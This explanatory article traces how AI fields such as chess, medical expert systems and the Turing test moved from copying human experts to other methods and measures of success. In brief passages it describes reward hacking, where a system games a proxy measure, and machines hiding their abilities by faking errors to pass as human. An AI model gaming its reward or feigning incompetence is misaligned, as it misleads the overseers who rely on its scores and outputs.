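# How AI fields stopped imitating human experts, and how they judged success afterwards

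## Copying experts and the ways of judging a system

Expert imitation means building a computer system to copy an expert's reasoning, decisions, or both. Researchers in many fields of artificial intelligence (AI) began this way from about 1950 onwards, because a skilled person was often the only working example of the skill they wanted. In chess, speech recognition, translation, Go and several other fields, developers later got better results from methods that no expert uses. This made systems harder to judge. When the aim was to match the expert, developers could score a system by how often it did what the expert did. Once a system might be better than the expert, any disagreement could be the system's mistake or the expert's, and the score did not show which.

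### Reasoning, decisions and two ways of learning

A developer can copy a doctor's reasoning by asking which signs the doctor looks for, in what order, and what follows from each, and writing those steps into a program. If only the doctor's decisions matter, the developer can instead collect past cases with their diagnoses and accept any procedure that gives the same diagnoses, even one unlike the doctor's thinking. Slatter's *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design* reviewed this choice for expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow field. The builders of INTERNIST, a program for internal medicine, modelled a diagnostician's reasoning, but most of the better-known systems were built by people who wanted expert-level results and had little or no intention of copying how experts think. Slatter doubted that a pure copy of an expert's thinking could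 ever improve on the expert, because it would also copy the expert's weaknesses. Chess programmers faced a similar choice between Claude Shannon's two types of program, one that examines every move and one that, like a human player, examines only a promising few.

Supervised learning is the usual way to copy decisions. Developers assemble examples, each pairing a situation with the answer an expert gave. Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the expert's answers more likely. The trained program can answer cases that were not among the examples, and the expert never has to explain their choices. In KDnuggets' *Interview with Rich Sutton, the Father of Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Sutton said that learning a game from an expert's moves would limit the program's skill to the expert's. That is roughly right, with one known exception. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*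 (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) cites work from 1970 in which a simple statistical model, trained to mimic experts' predictions, predicted new cases better than the experts themselves. A likely reason is that such a model picks up the expert's general policy but not their occasional lapses. It would still copy errors that the expert makes consistently.

Reinforcement learning does not use the expert's answers. The program acts and receives a reward that depends on the result, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the program generates its own wins and losses by playing against itself. The British mathematician Alan Turing had already described teaching a machine by reward and punishment in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He noted that if these are the only channel, the pupil can receive no more information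 than the number of rewards and punishments applied. For example, a program that loses a sixty-move game learns that it lost, but not which move caused the loss. Sutton responds to this difficulty by arguing that such information is plentiful and is not limited by the supervisor's skill.

### Four judges and their requirements

The easiest way to judge a system is to measure how often it agrees with experts. Experts supply reference answers, and developers compute an agreement score, the share of cases in which the system does what an expert did or would do. Sometimes no other measure is available, which is why builders of expert systems called the expert's opinion the "gold standard". The method works only if the experts are clearly better than the system and mostly agree with one another. A simulation in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) illustrates why agreement among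 experts matters. On yes-or-no questions where an expert has only a 60% chance of giving the same label as the other experts, someone tossing a coin has a 50% chance, so the expert does only ten percentage points better than guessing.

Contests avoid this trouble. A game of chess, for example, ends in a win, a draw or a loss whatever anyone thinks of the moves. Contests need rules that settle the result without an appeal to opinion, and they need strong opponents, because they measure a player's strength only relative to the others who take part.

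Outside games, developers can measure effects in the world: how much pupils learned from a tutoring program, or whether a new protein binds its target in a laboratory. Like games won, these are outcome measures, which measure the result regardless of the method that produced it. Observing outcomes in the world takes time and money, and the results often mean little without a comparison group that shows what would have happened anyway. People therefore tend to settle for a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they want, as an exam score stands in for understanding. A system can then score well on the proxy without achieving what it stands for, which is called gaming the measure or reward hacking. Reinforcement learning makes this danger worse, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward.

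Formal checks apply fixed rules to a finished answer. For example, anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, regardless of how someone found them. Proof checkers, programs that test each step of a mathematical argument, work the same way. Formal checks require a problem stated in exact language and a checker without faults. Somebody must also make sure that the formal statement means what people intended, because the checker cannot test that.

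An overseer, the person or system that must decide whether another system's output is acceptable, has to rely on one or more of these judges. The choice matters most when a system may be superhuman, meaning better than the best humans at a stated task by a stated measure. Agreement with experts is a poor measure for this because a system loses points whenever it disagrees with the experts, even when it is right.

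### What an agreement score can and cannot show

Suppose an expert answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A system can be scored on how often it agrees with the expert or on how often it matches the ground truth, which is the correct answer to each question. A perfect system disagrees with the expert on the 10 questions the expert got wrong, so its agreement score is 90. A perfect copy of the expert has an agreement score of 100, but it repeats the 10 mistakes and gets only 90 questions right. The copy therefore ranks higher than the perfect system on agreement and lower on ground truth.

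Now take a system that agrees with the expert on 85 questions and differs on 15. With only two possible answers, exactly one of the pair is right whenever they differ. Let x be the number of differences that fall on the expert's 10 mistakes. The system is right on those x questions. The remaining 15 − x differences fall on questions that the expert got right, and there the system is wrong. Its total is therefore:

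right answers = 90 − (15 − x) + x = 75 + 2x

Since the expert made 10 mistakes, x can be anything from 0 to 10. At x = 0 the system has 75 right answers and is much worse than the expert. At x = 10 it has 95 and is better. The agreement score is 85 in both cases. The same calculation for other scores gives these ranges:

| Agreement with the expert, out of 100 | Fewest right answers | Most right answers |
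|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 70 | 60 | 80 |
| 85 | 75 | 95 |
| 90 | 80 | 100 |
| 95 | 85 | 95 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 |

Agreement with the expert is a usable guide to quality when scores are low. A system that scores 50 is certainly worse than one that scores 85, and no system that scores 80 or less can beat the expert. Near the expert's level, the ranges of possible results overlap so much that a system scoring 85 may get ten more answers right than one scoring 95. Above 90, the best possible result falls as agreement rises, so a developer who pushes agreement from 90 towards 100 may be teaching a system that was better than the expert to make the expert's mistakes.

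A system's position within its range depends on whether it errs on the same questions as the expert. A system with an agreement score of 85 gets about 94 answers right if its errors are independent of the expert's, but 75 if it repeats all of the expert's errors. Training a system on the expert's decisions pushes it towards the lower figure.

Medical statisticians know the problem well, because they often have to compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. In its guidance on such studies, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, warns that "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." It recommends that makers report "percent agreement" rather than accuracy unless they have compared the test with a recognised reference standard, which may include following patients over time. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) calculated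 how far agreement and accuracy can differ for BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. Compared with laboratory PCR tests, it appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. Obradović put the true figure between 20% and 23.9%, assuming that PCR itself detects only 90% of infections and gives no false alarms. The apparent figure was too low because infections that both tests missed had counted as agreement.

AI developers encounter cases at both ends of the table. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a dataset of Tamil telephone speech for training systems to detect when a speaker has finished. It estimates, from 197 clips that one listener checked, that 97.1% of the labels are correct. The paper's best model matched the labels in 86.13% of cases, so by the arithmetic above its true accuracy is between about 83% and 89%, and most of its disagreements with the labels must be its own errors. Agreement with the labels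 is still a useful measure of this model, but it would not be for one that scored much above 97.1%, because that model would have to be reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

*Accuracy is Not Agreement* (2025) compares models that classify written crash reports. Among the specialised models, the one that best matched the recorded labels, with 83% accuracy, agreed with experts least, in about 82% of cases. Two others agreed with experts in about 90%. The recorded labels are doubtful, though, because individual experts matched them in only 49% to 67% of cases, and some of those mismatches may be errors in the records. The ranking therefore depends on whether models are compared with the labels or with the experts, and we can't tell from the data which was right.

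Xu and colleagues proposed a way to show that a system beats human labellers when nobody has the ground truth. It compares two limits:

- *A ceiling for the humans.* Two people who are each right 90% of the time, independently, are both right 81% of the time, so they must agree at least that often. Run backwards, and with a large pool of labellers, average agreement of 81% means average accuracy of at most 90%. This holds as long as one labeller's being right does not make another less likely to be.
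- *A floor for the system.* Its agreement with the majority label counts as its minimum accuracy, provided that where the majority is wrong, the system gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. For the system that scored 85 above, this means that x is more than 5 and the number of right answers more than 85.

If the lower bound on the system's accuracy is above the upper bound on the average labeller's, the system is better than the average labeller. Xu and colleagues used this method to identify several models that were probably superhuman at judging the sentiment of a text and at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This conclusion depends mostly on the proviso about the majority's mistakes. A model that has learned from similar labels may well repeat those mistakes, and one that copies the majority perfectly violates the proviso. It is also easier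 to beat the average labeller than the best one.

### Turing's test and the comparison with flight

The early dispute about imitation concerned AI as a whole. In Turing's "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Most later readers changed the interrogator's question to which player is human. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. According to *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, Turing was always careful to write of a "game", and commentators turned it into a test.

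The best argument for Turing's proposal is that people had no agreed definition of thinking but already judged other minds by conversation. An examiner in an oral exam does this to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it by rote. Questions and answers can cover almost any subject, and typed messages hide looks and voice. Turing let builders use any technique on a digital computer, so the machine has to imitate human answers but need not imitate the reasoning behind them. Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, defended indistinguishability from a person as a scientific criterion.

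Turing raised the main objection to his imitation game, which is that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection "a very strong one" but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. That answer doesn't cover a capable machine that fails because it is unlike a person. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and replies 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

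Hayes and Ford (1995) argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that this need to hide ability was a reason to abandon the goal. The winning program in the Loebner competition, a staged version of the test, sometimes mistyped a word and then backspaced at human typing speed. Some judges in the same competition mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs of information. Hayes and Ford also faulted the test as an experiment. It looks for the absence of a difference, so a pass may mean only that the interrogator asked poor questions, and it gives no credit for partial progress. More broadly, they objected that programs are often useful in the ways they differ from people, and that judging the field by imitation ends up excluding its own successes.

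Later trials with language models, programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text, support much of this. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a 2026 study in which interrogators chatted with a person and a model at the same time. They picked the model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a character to play, and 36% of the time without those instructions. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, attributed the success to humanlike mistakes and said that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The results also vary with the rules and with who takes part. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant misidentified the model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish, but also describes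 an earlier trial among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about the physical experience.

In their best-known argument, Hayes and Ford compare AI with flight. Early designers of flying machines added beaks and flapping wings because birds were the only example they had. Progress came quickly once engineers set functional goals and pursued them by any means. The Wright brothers worked on power-to-weight ratio, lift, stability and control one at a time, using unbirdlike devices such as box kites and launch catapults. Experiments with artificial flyers then led to the idea of the airfoil, the wing section that produces lift, and only afterwards could people recognise one in a gull's wing. Aircraft fly faster and higher than any bird, but Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever land on a branch. They wrote that when ignorance was almost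 total, it made sense for the early designers to copy as much as possible, if only to find out which features mattered.

The comparison with flight is strongest in fields where success is as easy to observe as staying in the air. The Wrights could see whether a machine flew without asking how closely it resembled a bird. Turing had no comparable measure for thinking, so he relied on an interrogator.

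## Chess: from human-like move selection to exhaustive search, 1950–1997

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) argued for beginning with chess because the game has a clear result and most people at the time thought that playing it well required thinking. He saw little practical use for a chess machine, but hoped that solving the problem would act as a "wedge" for solving others, such as translation, logical deduction and the routing of telephone calls.

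### Shannon's two types of program

In principle, a computer could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that calculated one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore has to stop before the end of the game and estimate which side has the better position.

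Shannon based that estimate on what chess players already taught one another. His sample formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It deducts half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The program subtracts Black's total from White's, so White wants a high score and Black a low one.

The program looks ahead using a rule called minimax, which assumes that each side will choose its best move. Shannon's example has three possible moves for White and three replies by Black to each. The lowest score in each row below comes from his paper, and the others are made up for illustration.

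| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | +3 | −7 |
| C | 0 | +5 | −6 | −6 |

Move B could lead to +9, the best score in the table, but only if Black plays badly, since Black's best reply brings the score down to −7. White compares each move's lowest score and plays A, which guarantees at least +1. To look further ahead, the program scores the positions at the end of every line and works back to the current position, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

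Shannon's Type A program searches every legal move down to a fixed depth and scores the resulting positions with a formula. He expected it to be slow, because three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, which would take over 16 minutes to score at a microsecond each. He also expected it to play badly, because the search might stop in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the formula shows White nine points ahead even though the game is level.

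Chess masters look at far fewer positions than an exhaustive search does. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud while choosing a move, and Shannon reported one case in which a master considered 16 lines and 44 positions in all. Shannon's Type B program searches more like a master. It follows each line until the position is quiet, with no piece about to be captured, and it uses a screening rule to drop moves that seem pointless. The rule favoured checks, captures and attacks. Shannon warned that the rule must not discard moves that merely look bad, because leaving a piece where the opponent can take it is sometimes the strongest move.

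Shannon preferred Type B mainly because it was efficient. He said he was not suggesting a strategy "in our own image". A computer is fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so he thought it should calculate more than people do. But each further pair of moves multiplied the work by a thousand, so he expected even a little selection to save a great deal of time. Selection would help only if a program could reliably tell promising moves from poor ones, and nobody yet knew whether one could.

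### Programs modelled on human players

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had a stronger reason to copy people. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell worked from 1955 on using computer simulation to understand the human mind, and the NSS chess program, named after the three men's initials, was an early result. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) said that such a theory should explain which processes people use to solve problems and predict the incidental things that happen along the way. By that standard, a program that made a beginner's typical mistakes could succeed, while one that played brilliantly by inhuman means would fail. Winning still mattered to Simon. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* records his 1957 forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

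The three also helped to develop a shortcut that later made human-like selection less necessary. Suppose the program has calculated that move A in the table above guarantees +1. It then examines move B and finds that the second reply leads to −7. It can skip the third reply, because B is worse than A whatever that reply leads to. Several programmers, including the AI researcher John McCarthy, independently invented this method, which is called alpha-beta pruning. Unlike Shannon's screening rule, which might discard the best move, alpha-beta pruning always gives the same choice as a full search. In the best case, it lets a program search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation.

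Mikhail Botvinnik, a Soviet engineer who had been world champion for 13 years, was unusually well placed to put a master's method into a program. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) describes him as a spectator at that year's world computer championship in Toronto who was working on a program of his own. He believed in the machine's potential: "Man is limited, man gets tired, man's program changes very slowly." His program, Pioneer, was meant to search only the lines that served a plan. It solved some difficult set positions but never became a tournament program.

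Shannon had already pointed out that a person can learn a general idea from one or two examples in a chess book, but a computer needs an exact description of the situation, with all its limits and special cases. Botvinnik was a great player, but he could not supply such a description for the whole game.

### How Slate and Atkin came to search every move

The most successful program of the 1970s began as a Type B program. Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen started it at Northwestern University in 1968, and David Slate joined them a year later. The version called Chess 3.6 quickly scored each possible move and searched only the few that scored best. Chess 3.6 and its predecessors won the first three US computer chess championships, from 1970 to 1972.

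The Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes Slate and Atkin's account of why they rewrote their program. Although it was unbeaten, they thought it was crude and expected its weakness to come out in "a series of ridiculous, humiliating blunders". It had needed only "reasonable-looking" moves to beat the other entrants. They had also grown increasingly dissatisfied with the part that picked plausible moves. In 1973 they rewrote the program and, after a suggestion from the psychologist Peter Frey, replaced selective search with what they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm", which examined every legal move. The new version, Chess 4.0, won the championship that August after only a few months' work.

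Their account shows that a selective program won the first championships, so contest results up to 1972 favoured the more human-like design. Its developers gave it up because they knew how it worked and could see faults that their opponents were too weak to expose. This contradicts a common version of the story. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) writes that programs of Shannon's Type A had driven out all others by the end of the 1960s, and elsewhere that Chess 4.0 won the first championships. Chess 4.0 first appears in the news release for the *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (1973), which was run by the computing society ACM.

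Full search probably succeeded in part because it avoids the mistake Shannon had warned about. A program that picks moves by their appearance will sometimes discard the one that matters, and one such mistake can lose a game. Chess 4.0 and its successors also saved a lot of repeated work by storing positions they had already scored, in case a different order of moves led back to them. They searched to a shallow depth first so they could try the most promising moves early in the deeper search. Full-search programs generally kept Shannon's other improvement, following captures until the position was quiet.

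A few selective programs survived until 1980, when one of them, Chaos, tied for first place in the world computer championship with Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine with special chess circuits. Belle won the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence yet that searching deeper more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. One playoff is weak evidence, and Belle's advantage came from its circuits as well as its method. Still, full search could use faster circuits directly, whereas extra speed could not correct a selective program's bad rule for choosing which moves to examine.

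### Ratings, matches and Deep Blue

Match results gave programmers a judge that ignored how a program chose its moves. To compare players who had never met, they used the rating system of Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If player A has rating R(A) and player B has rating R(B), A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is:

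expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

When a player rated 2,200 meets one rated 2,000, the weaker player's rating minus the stronger player's, divided by 400, is −0.5, and 10 to the power of −0.5 is about 0.32. The stronger player's expected score is therefore 1/1.32, or 0.76 per game, which is about 4.6 points in a six-game match. After each game, the system changes both ratings by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the multiple is 20, the stronger player gains about 5 rating points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

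In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7 with a score of 4½ to 1½, about what the formula predicts for a player rated 200 points higher. According to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*, the game he lost was the first a computer had won against a master.

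Chess ratings predict results only from the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A rating that a program earns against other programs therefore can't be compared with human ratings unless programs also play people. By 1977 the Northwestern program had won the Minnesota Open and a section of a Californian tournament, both against only human opponents. *Chess and Informatics* dates the first program with a master's rating to 1981. In 1988 two programs from Carnegie Mellon University defeated grandmasters. HiTech beat Arnold Denker in a match, and Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, in a tournament game.

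Members of the Deep Thought team later built Deep Blue at IBM. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in 1996. In May 1997, forty years after Simon's forecast, an improved version beat him in New York by 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, while de Groot's master had considered 44 for a whole move. It also followed forcing lines well beyond its normal depth. It still relied heavily on human knowledge, as grandmasters had helped to prepare its openings and adjust its scoring formula, which used thousands of features.

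The 1997 match was weaker evidence of Deep Blue's superiority than the headlines suggested. Its score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a rating advantage of about 60 points, and six games are too few to establish an advantage that small. Two equal players who drew half their games would each have about a 39% chance of winning such a match. Kasparov scored more points than the machine over their two matches combined, although the 1997 version was stronger than the one he had beaten. IBM retired Deep Blue without a rematch, so it remained unclear which was better in 1997. Later programs beat the best players consistently, which settled whether computers could outplay them.

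### The dispute over what the contests had achieved

McCarthy had wanted chess to do for AI what the fruit fly *Drosophila* did for genetics, as a simple case from which researchers could learn something general. In *Chess as the Drosophila of AI* (McCarthy, 1990), he credits the comparison to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have used it to answer physicists annoyed at how much computer time he spent on chess. After Deep Blue's win, McCarthy complained that chess programming had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies.

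Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote one of the strongest chess programs of the mid-1980s and then moved to draughts, told The Independent that nobody in computer chess cared about anything except finishing half a point ahead in a tournament. "That's not research," he said. Good results could also hide a program's weaknesses. Hans Berliner, a correspondence chess champion who became a computer scientist, argued in his 1974 dissertation that a program's lack of any overall plan often went unnoticed because most problems in a chess game are tactical and immediate.

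Ensmenger explains how the field could drift toward exhaustive search without anyone deciding that it should. Minimax search was easy to program, and people could adjust the scoring formula without breaking the rest of the program. Most importantly, programs improved whenever computers did, and yearly tournaments made the improvement visible. AI researchers as a whole had promised more than they delivered, so they valued steady, measurable progress. Other approaches showed no similar progress, and programmers abandoned them. Ensmenger compares this with genetics, where the fruit fly suited the study of inheritance and researchers neglected embryology. In his view, computer chess produced little fundamental theory, and interest in it declined as programs became stronger.

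Ensmenger writes that minimax improved linearly with hardware, which is true of the number of positions searched but not of the search depth. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking one move further takes about 30 times as many positions, or between five and six times as many with the best possible pruning. Depth grew steadily only because computers kept getting many times faster. Chess probably did not tie the whole of AI to one algorithm either, since the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI researchers increasingly lost interest in chess during the 1970s, as exhaustive search and competition took over. Ensmenger's argument is most convincing about the people who kept working on chess, because pursuing an idea that might have taken ten years to work would have meant losing tournaments every year until then.

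Those who stayed in computer chess replied that they had set out to build a program that won. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, later described the match with Kasparov as a contest between people in two roles, the performer and the toolmaker. Frey went further and argued in the 1980s that AI researchers should adopt the methods of computer chess, rather than the other way round. The reply is a strong defence of the engineering, and Hayes and Ford made the same case with their comparison to flight. It doesn't meet McCarthy's complaint, because a match result cannot show whether anyone has learned something useful for translation or logical deduction, as Shannon had hoped.

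### Thompson's endgame table and the human window

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, one of Belle's builders, computed the best play, rather than estimating it, for every position with king and queen against king and rook, an ending that the side with the queen can nearly always win. A programmer can build a table of such results by working backwards from positions that are already decided. The program marks every position from which the stronger side can reach a decided position, and every position in which the weaker side cannot avoid one. It then treats the marked positions as decided and repeats the process until it finds no more. *Notes on Queen and King vs. Rook and King* (1980) explains why the task is manageable. Four pieces on 64 squares give 64⁴ arrangements, or about 17 million, and the symmetry of the board cuts that to about two million. Counting each arrangement twice, once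 for each side to move, gives roughly the four million entries in Thompson's table.

Masters considered the ending routine and could normally win it against any human defender. In Toronto in 1977, the organisers invited Berliner and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day to demonstrate the win against Thompson's table, which chose the moves for the rook's side. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes a report by the British AI researcher Donald Michie that both men failed despite many attempts. In 1978 Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, also failed to win within 50 moves, after which the defender may claim a draw if there has been no capture or pawn move. *Mark Rubery Chess* reports that Browne prepared for a rematch and captured the rook on move 50. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes other strong players in New Jersey who called the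 ending easy and then failed repeatedly.

The masters were right that the queen wins, but they underestimated how hard it is. They could not have learned this from playing one another, because none of their opponents knew the best defence. Thompson's table contained the ground truth for this ending, so a program could assess the experts' moves, whereas experts had usually assessed the program's.

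Berliner and Day naturally wanted to know what ideas lay behind the defence. Thompson could not tell them, and the table contained only positions and moves. Michie took this as a warning about computers in general. He argued that designers should keep a program's decisions within what he called the "human window", where people can follow and check them. The idea depends on two requirements:

- *People can understand the method.* A program that contains only the rules of chess and searches to the end of the game meets this requirement. Anyone can see why it is correct, but nobody could carry out the search in their head.
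- *People can carry it out.* A printed table meets this one. Anyone could look up a position and play the move, but they would have no idea why it was good.

The human window is the region in between, where a method meets both requirements. For queen against rook, a program might divide the task into stages, such as first driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only a few moves ahead in each. A player could follow that plan and notice if it went wrong. Van Emden and Vellino add that such a program may also need less memory than the table and less calculation than the full search.

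Whether a human window exists seems to depend on the task. The grandmaster Edmar Mednis had Belle analyse the ending of queen against rook and knight and the related ending of queen against rook and bishop. Mednis (1991) reports that the results with the knight gave players easily understood procedures, while the wins with the bishop needed "awkward or even bizarre" move sequences. A designer who insisted that a program stay within the human window might have to give up some of the wins with the bishop.

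People can also check a method they cannot follow. A second program can confirm that every entry in an endgame table is consistent with the entries one move later, which gives good grounds for trusting a move nobody understands. Michie was more worried about work where no such check exists and a person has to step in when something goes wrong. His example was a Dutch steel mill in the 1970s, where the Hoogovens company had a computer control the roller speeds and kept its human operators as supervisors. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to interfere when it was working better than they could. After they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to step in when it went wrong.

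## Expert systems, speech recognition and machine translation, 1970s to 2020s

When researchers in the 1970s wrote programs to advise doctors, they copied specialists' knowledge and asked other specialists to judge the advice. Chess programmers could test a program by playing it against people, and in a few endings they could compute the right move. Medicine has no equivalent of either test, because each patient gets one course of treatment and nobody can observe how that patient would have fared on another.

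### Building a system from an expert's rules

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. The developers asked specialists how they handled particular patients and turned the answers into several hundred if-then rules. For example, a rule might list a certain bacterium as a likely cause if the patient had recently had brain surgery and a stained sample showed cells of a certain shape. The developers then ran the program on old cases, showed the specialists where it went wrong, and added or changed rules.

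Most rules supplied evidence and not proof, so each carried a number for its strength. If one rule supported a conclusion with strength 0.5 and another with strength 0.4, the second closed 40% of the gap that remained between 0.5 and certainty:

combined strength = 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7

MYCIN worked backwards from the decision. To choose a drug, it needed a list of likely organisms, so it looked up every rule with a conclusion about organisms and prompted the doctor for the facts those rules needed. The doctor could ask to see the rule behind a question.

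The rules were separate from the program that applied them, so developers could add one without rewriting the rest. But obtaining the rules was slow, because specialists found it easier to decide a case than to state a rule that covered it. Botvinnik had the same difficulty in chess.

### The blinded evaluation of MYCIN

An early test of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret, because the specialists who judged it could tell which advice came from the computer and often disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) avoided the first problem by hiding which advice was MYCIN's. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a specialist in training, a hospital resident and a medical student each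 prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight meningitis specialists from outside Stanford then judged all 100 prescriptions, presented in random order and a standard format. Nobody told them that one of the prescribers was a computer. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation before rating every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The table counts both equivalent and alternative prescriptions as acceptable.

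| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to at least five evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist in training | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
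| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

The evaluators accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions and an average of 55.5% of those from the five faculty members. MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, a margin far too small to show that it was better. Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN compared favourably with the Stanford specialists, and the results support that, at least for ten hard cases.

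Even the top scorer fell well short of the maximum of 80, partly because the evaluators disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight evaluators prescribed penicillin alone. The other four would have added a second drug and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable.

The last column depends much less on opinion, because doctors eventually identified the cause of each infection. It doesn't match the evaluators' ratings well. Faculty member 5 never missed a treatable infection but received far fewer acceptable ratings than faculty member 1, who missed one. But a doctor could get a perfect result in that column by giving every patient several drugs. The doctors who treated the patients came close to this. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Unnecessary drugs can cause side effects and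 further infections, so the study also needed the panel.

### Slatter's case for and against copying experts' thinking

MYCIN's rules for meningitis drew on several specialists, published cases and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals, so the program did not copy any one doctor. Once a rare disease was in the rules, the program always checked for it. In his review, Slatter asked how much further designers should go in modelling how an expert thinks, a strategy he called "cognitive emulation".

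Slatter thought some resemblance to human experts was unavoidable, since expert systems used knowledge taken from experts and earlier programs without such knowledge had failed. Where an expert's judgement was the only available standard, simulating the expert's thinking was also a plausible way to meet it. Doctors had never used MYCIN daily despite its technical success, and a program that reasoned in familiar steps might be easier for them to understand and correct.

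Slatter concluded that designers should copy human experts selectively. He argued that people forget, handle probabilities badly and can consider only a few things at once. Experts in the same field also reason in different ways, and a designer can't usefully average their thinking. Psychologists had not worked out how experts think, and a pure copy could hardly improve on the expert.

If the expert a program was modelled on also judged it, the program would lose points for improving on that expert. The MYCIN study partly avoided this problem by using different people as prescribers and judges, and by letting the judges accept answers other than their own. Such a panel can rank a program above individual experts, but it can't recognise a treatment that is better than any its members would accept.

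### The soybean study: rules learned from examples

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two ways of getting an expert's knowledge into a program. One set of rules came from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnosed soybean diseases. A learning program worked out the other set from a few hundred diseased plants that pathologists had already diagnosed.

Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, show how one of the experts' rules worked. The important signs of powdery mildew were abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper leaf surface and an outbreak in August or September. Low rainfall and normal or high temperatures were supporting evidence. The important signs made up 80% of the score and the supporting ones 20%. A plant with all three important signs but only one of the two supporting signs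 scored:

0.8 × 3/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9

The same plant scored 0.79 for downy mildew. The program named powdery mildew first and listed downy mildew as an alternative because its score was within 0.2 of the best.

The learned rules could look odd to a pathologist. An obvious description of purple seed stain is purple seeds in September or October, but one version of the learned rule mentioned neither colour nor season. It required normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, which was apparently enough to separate this disease from the others in the examples.

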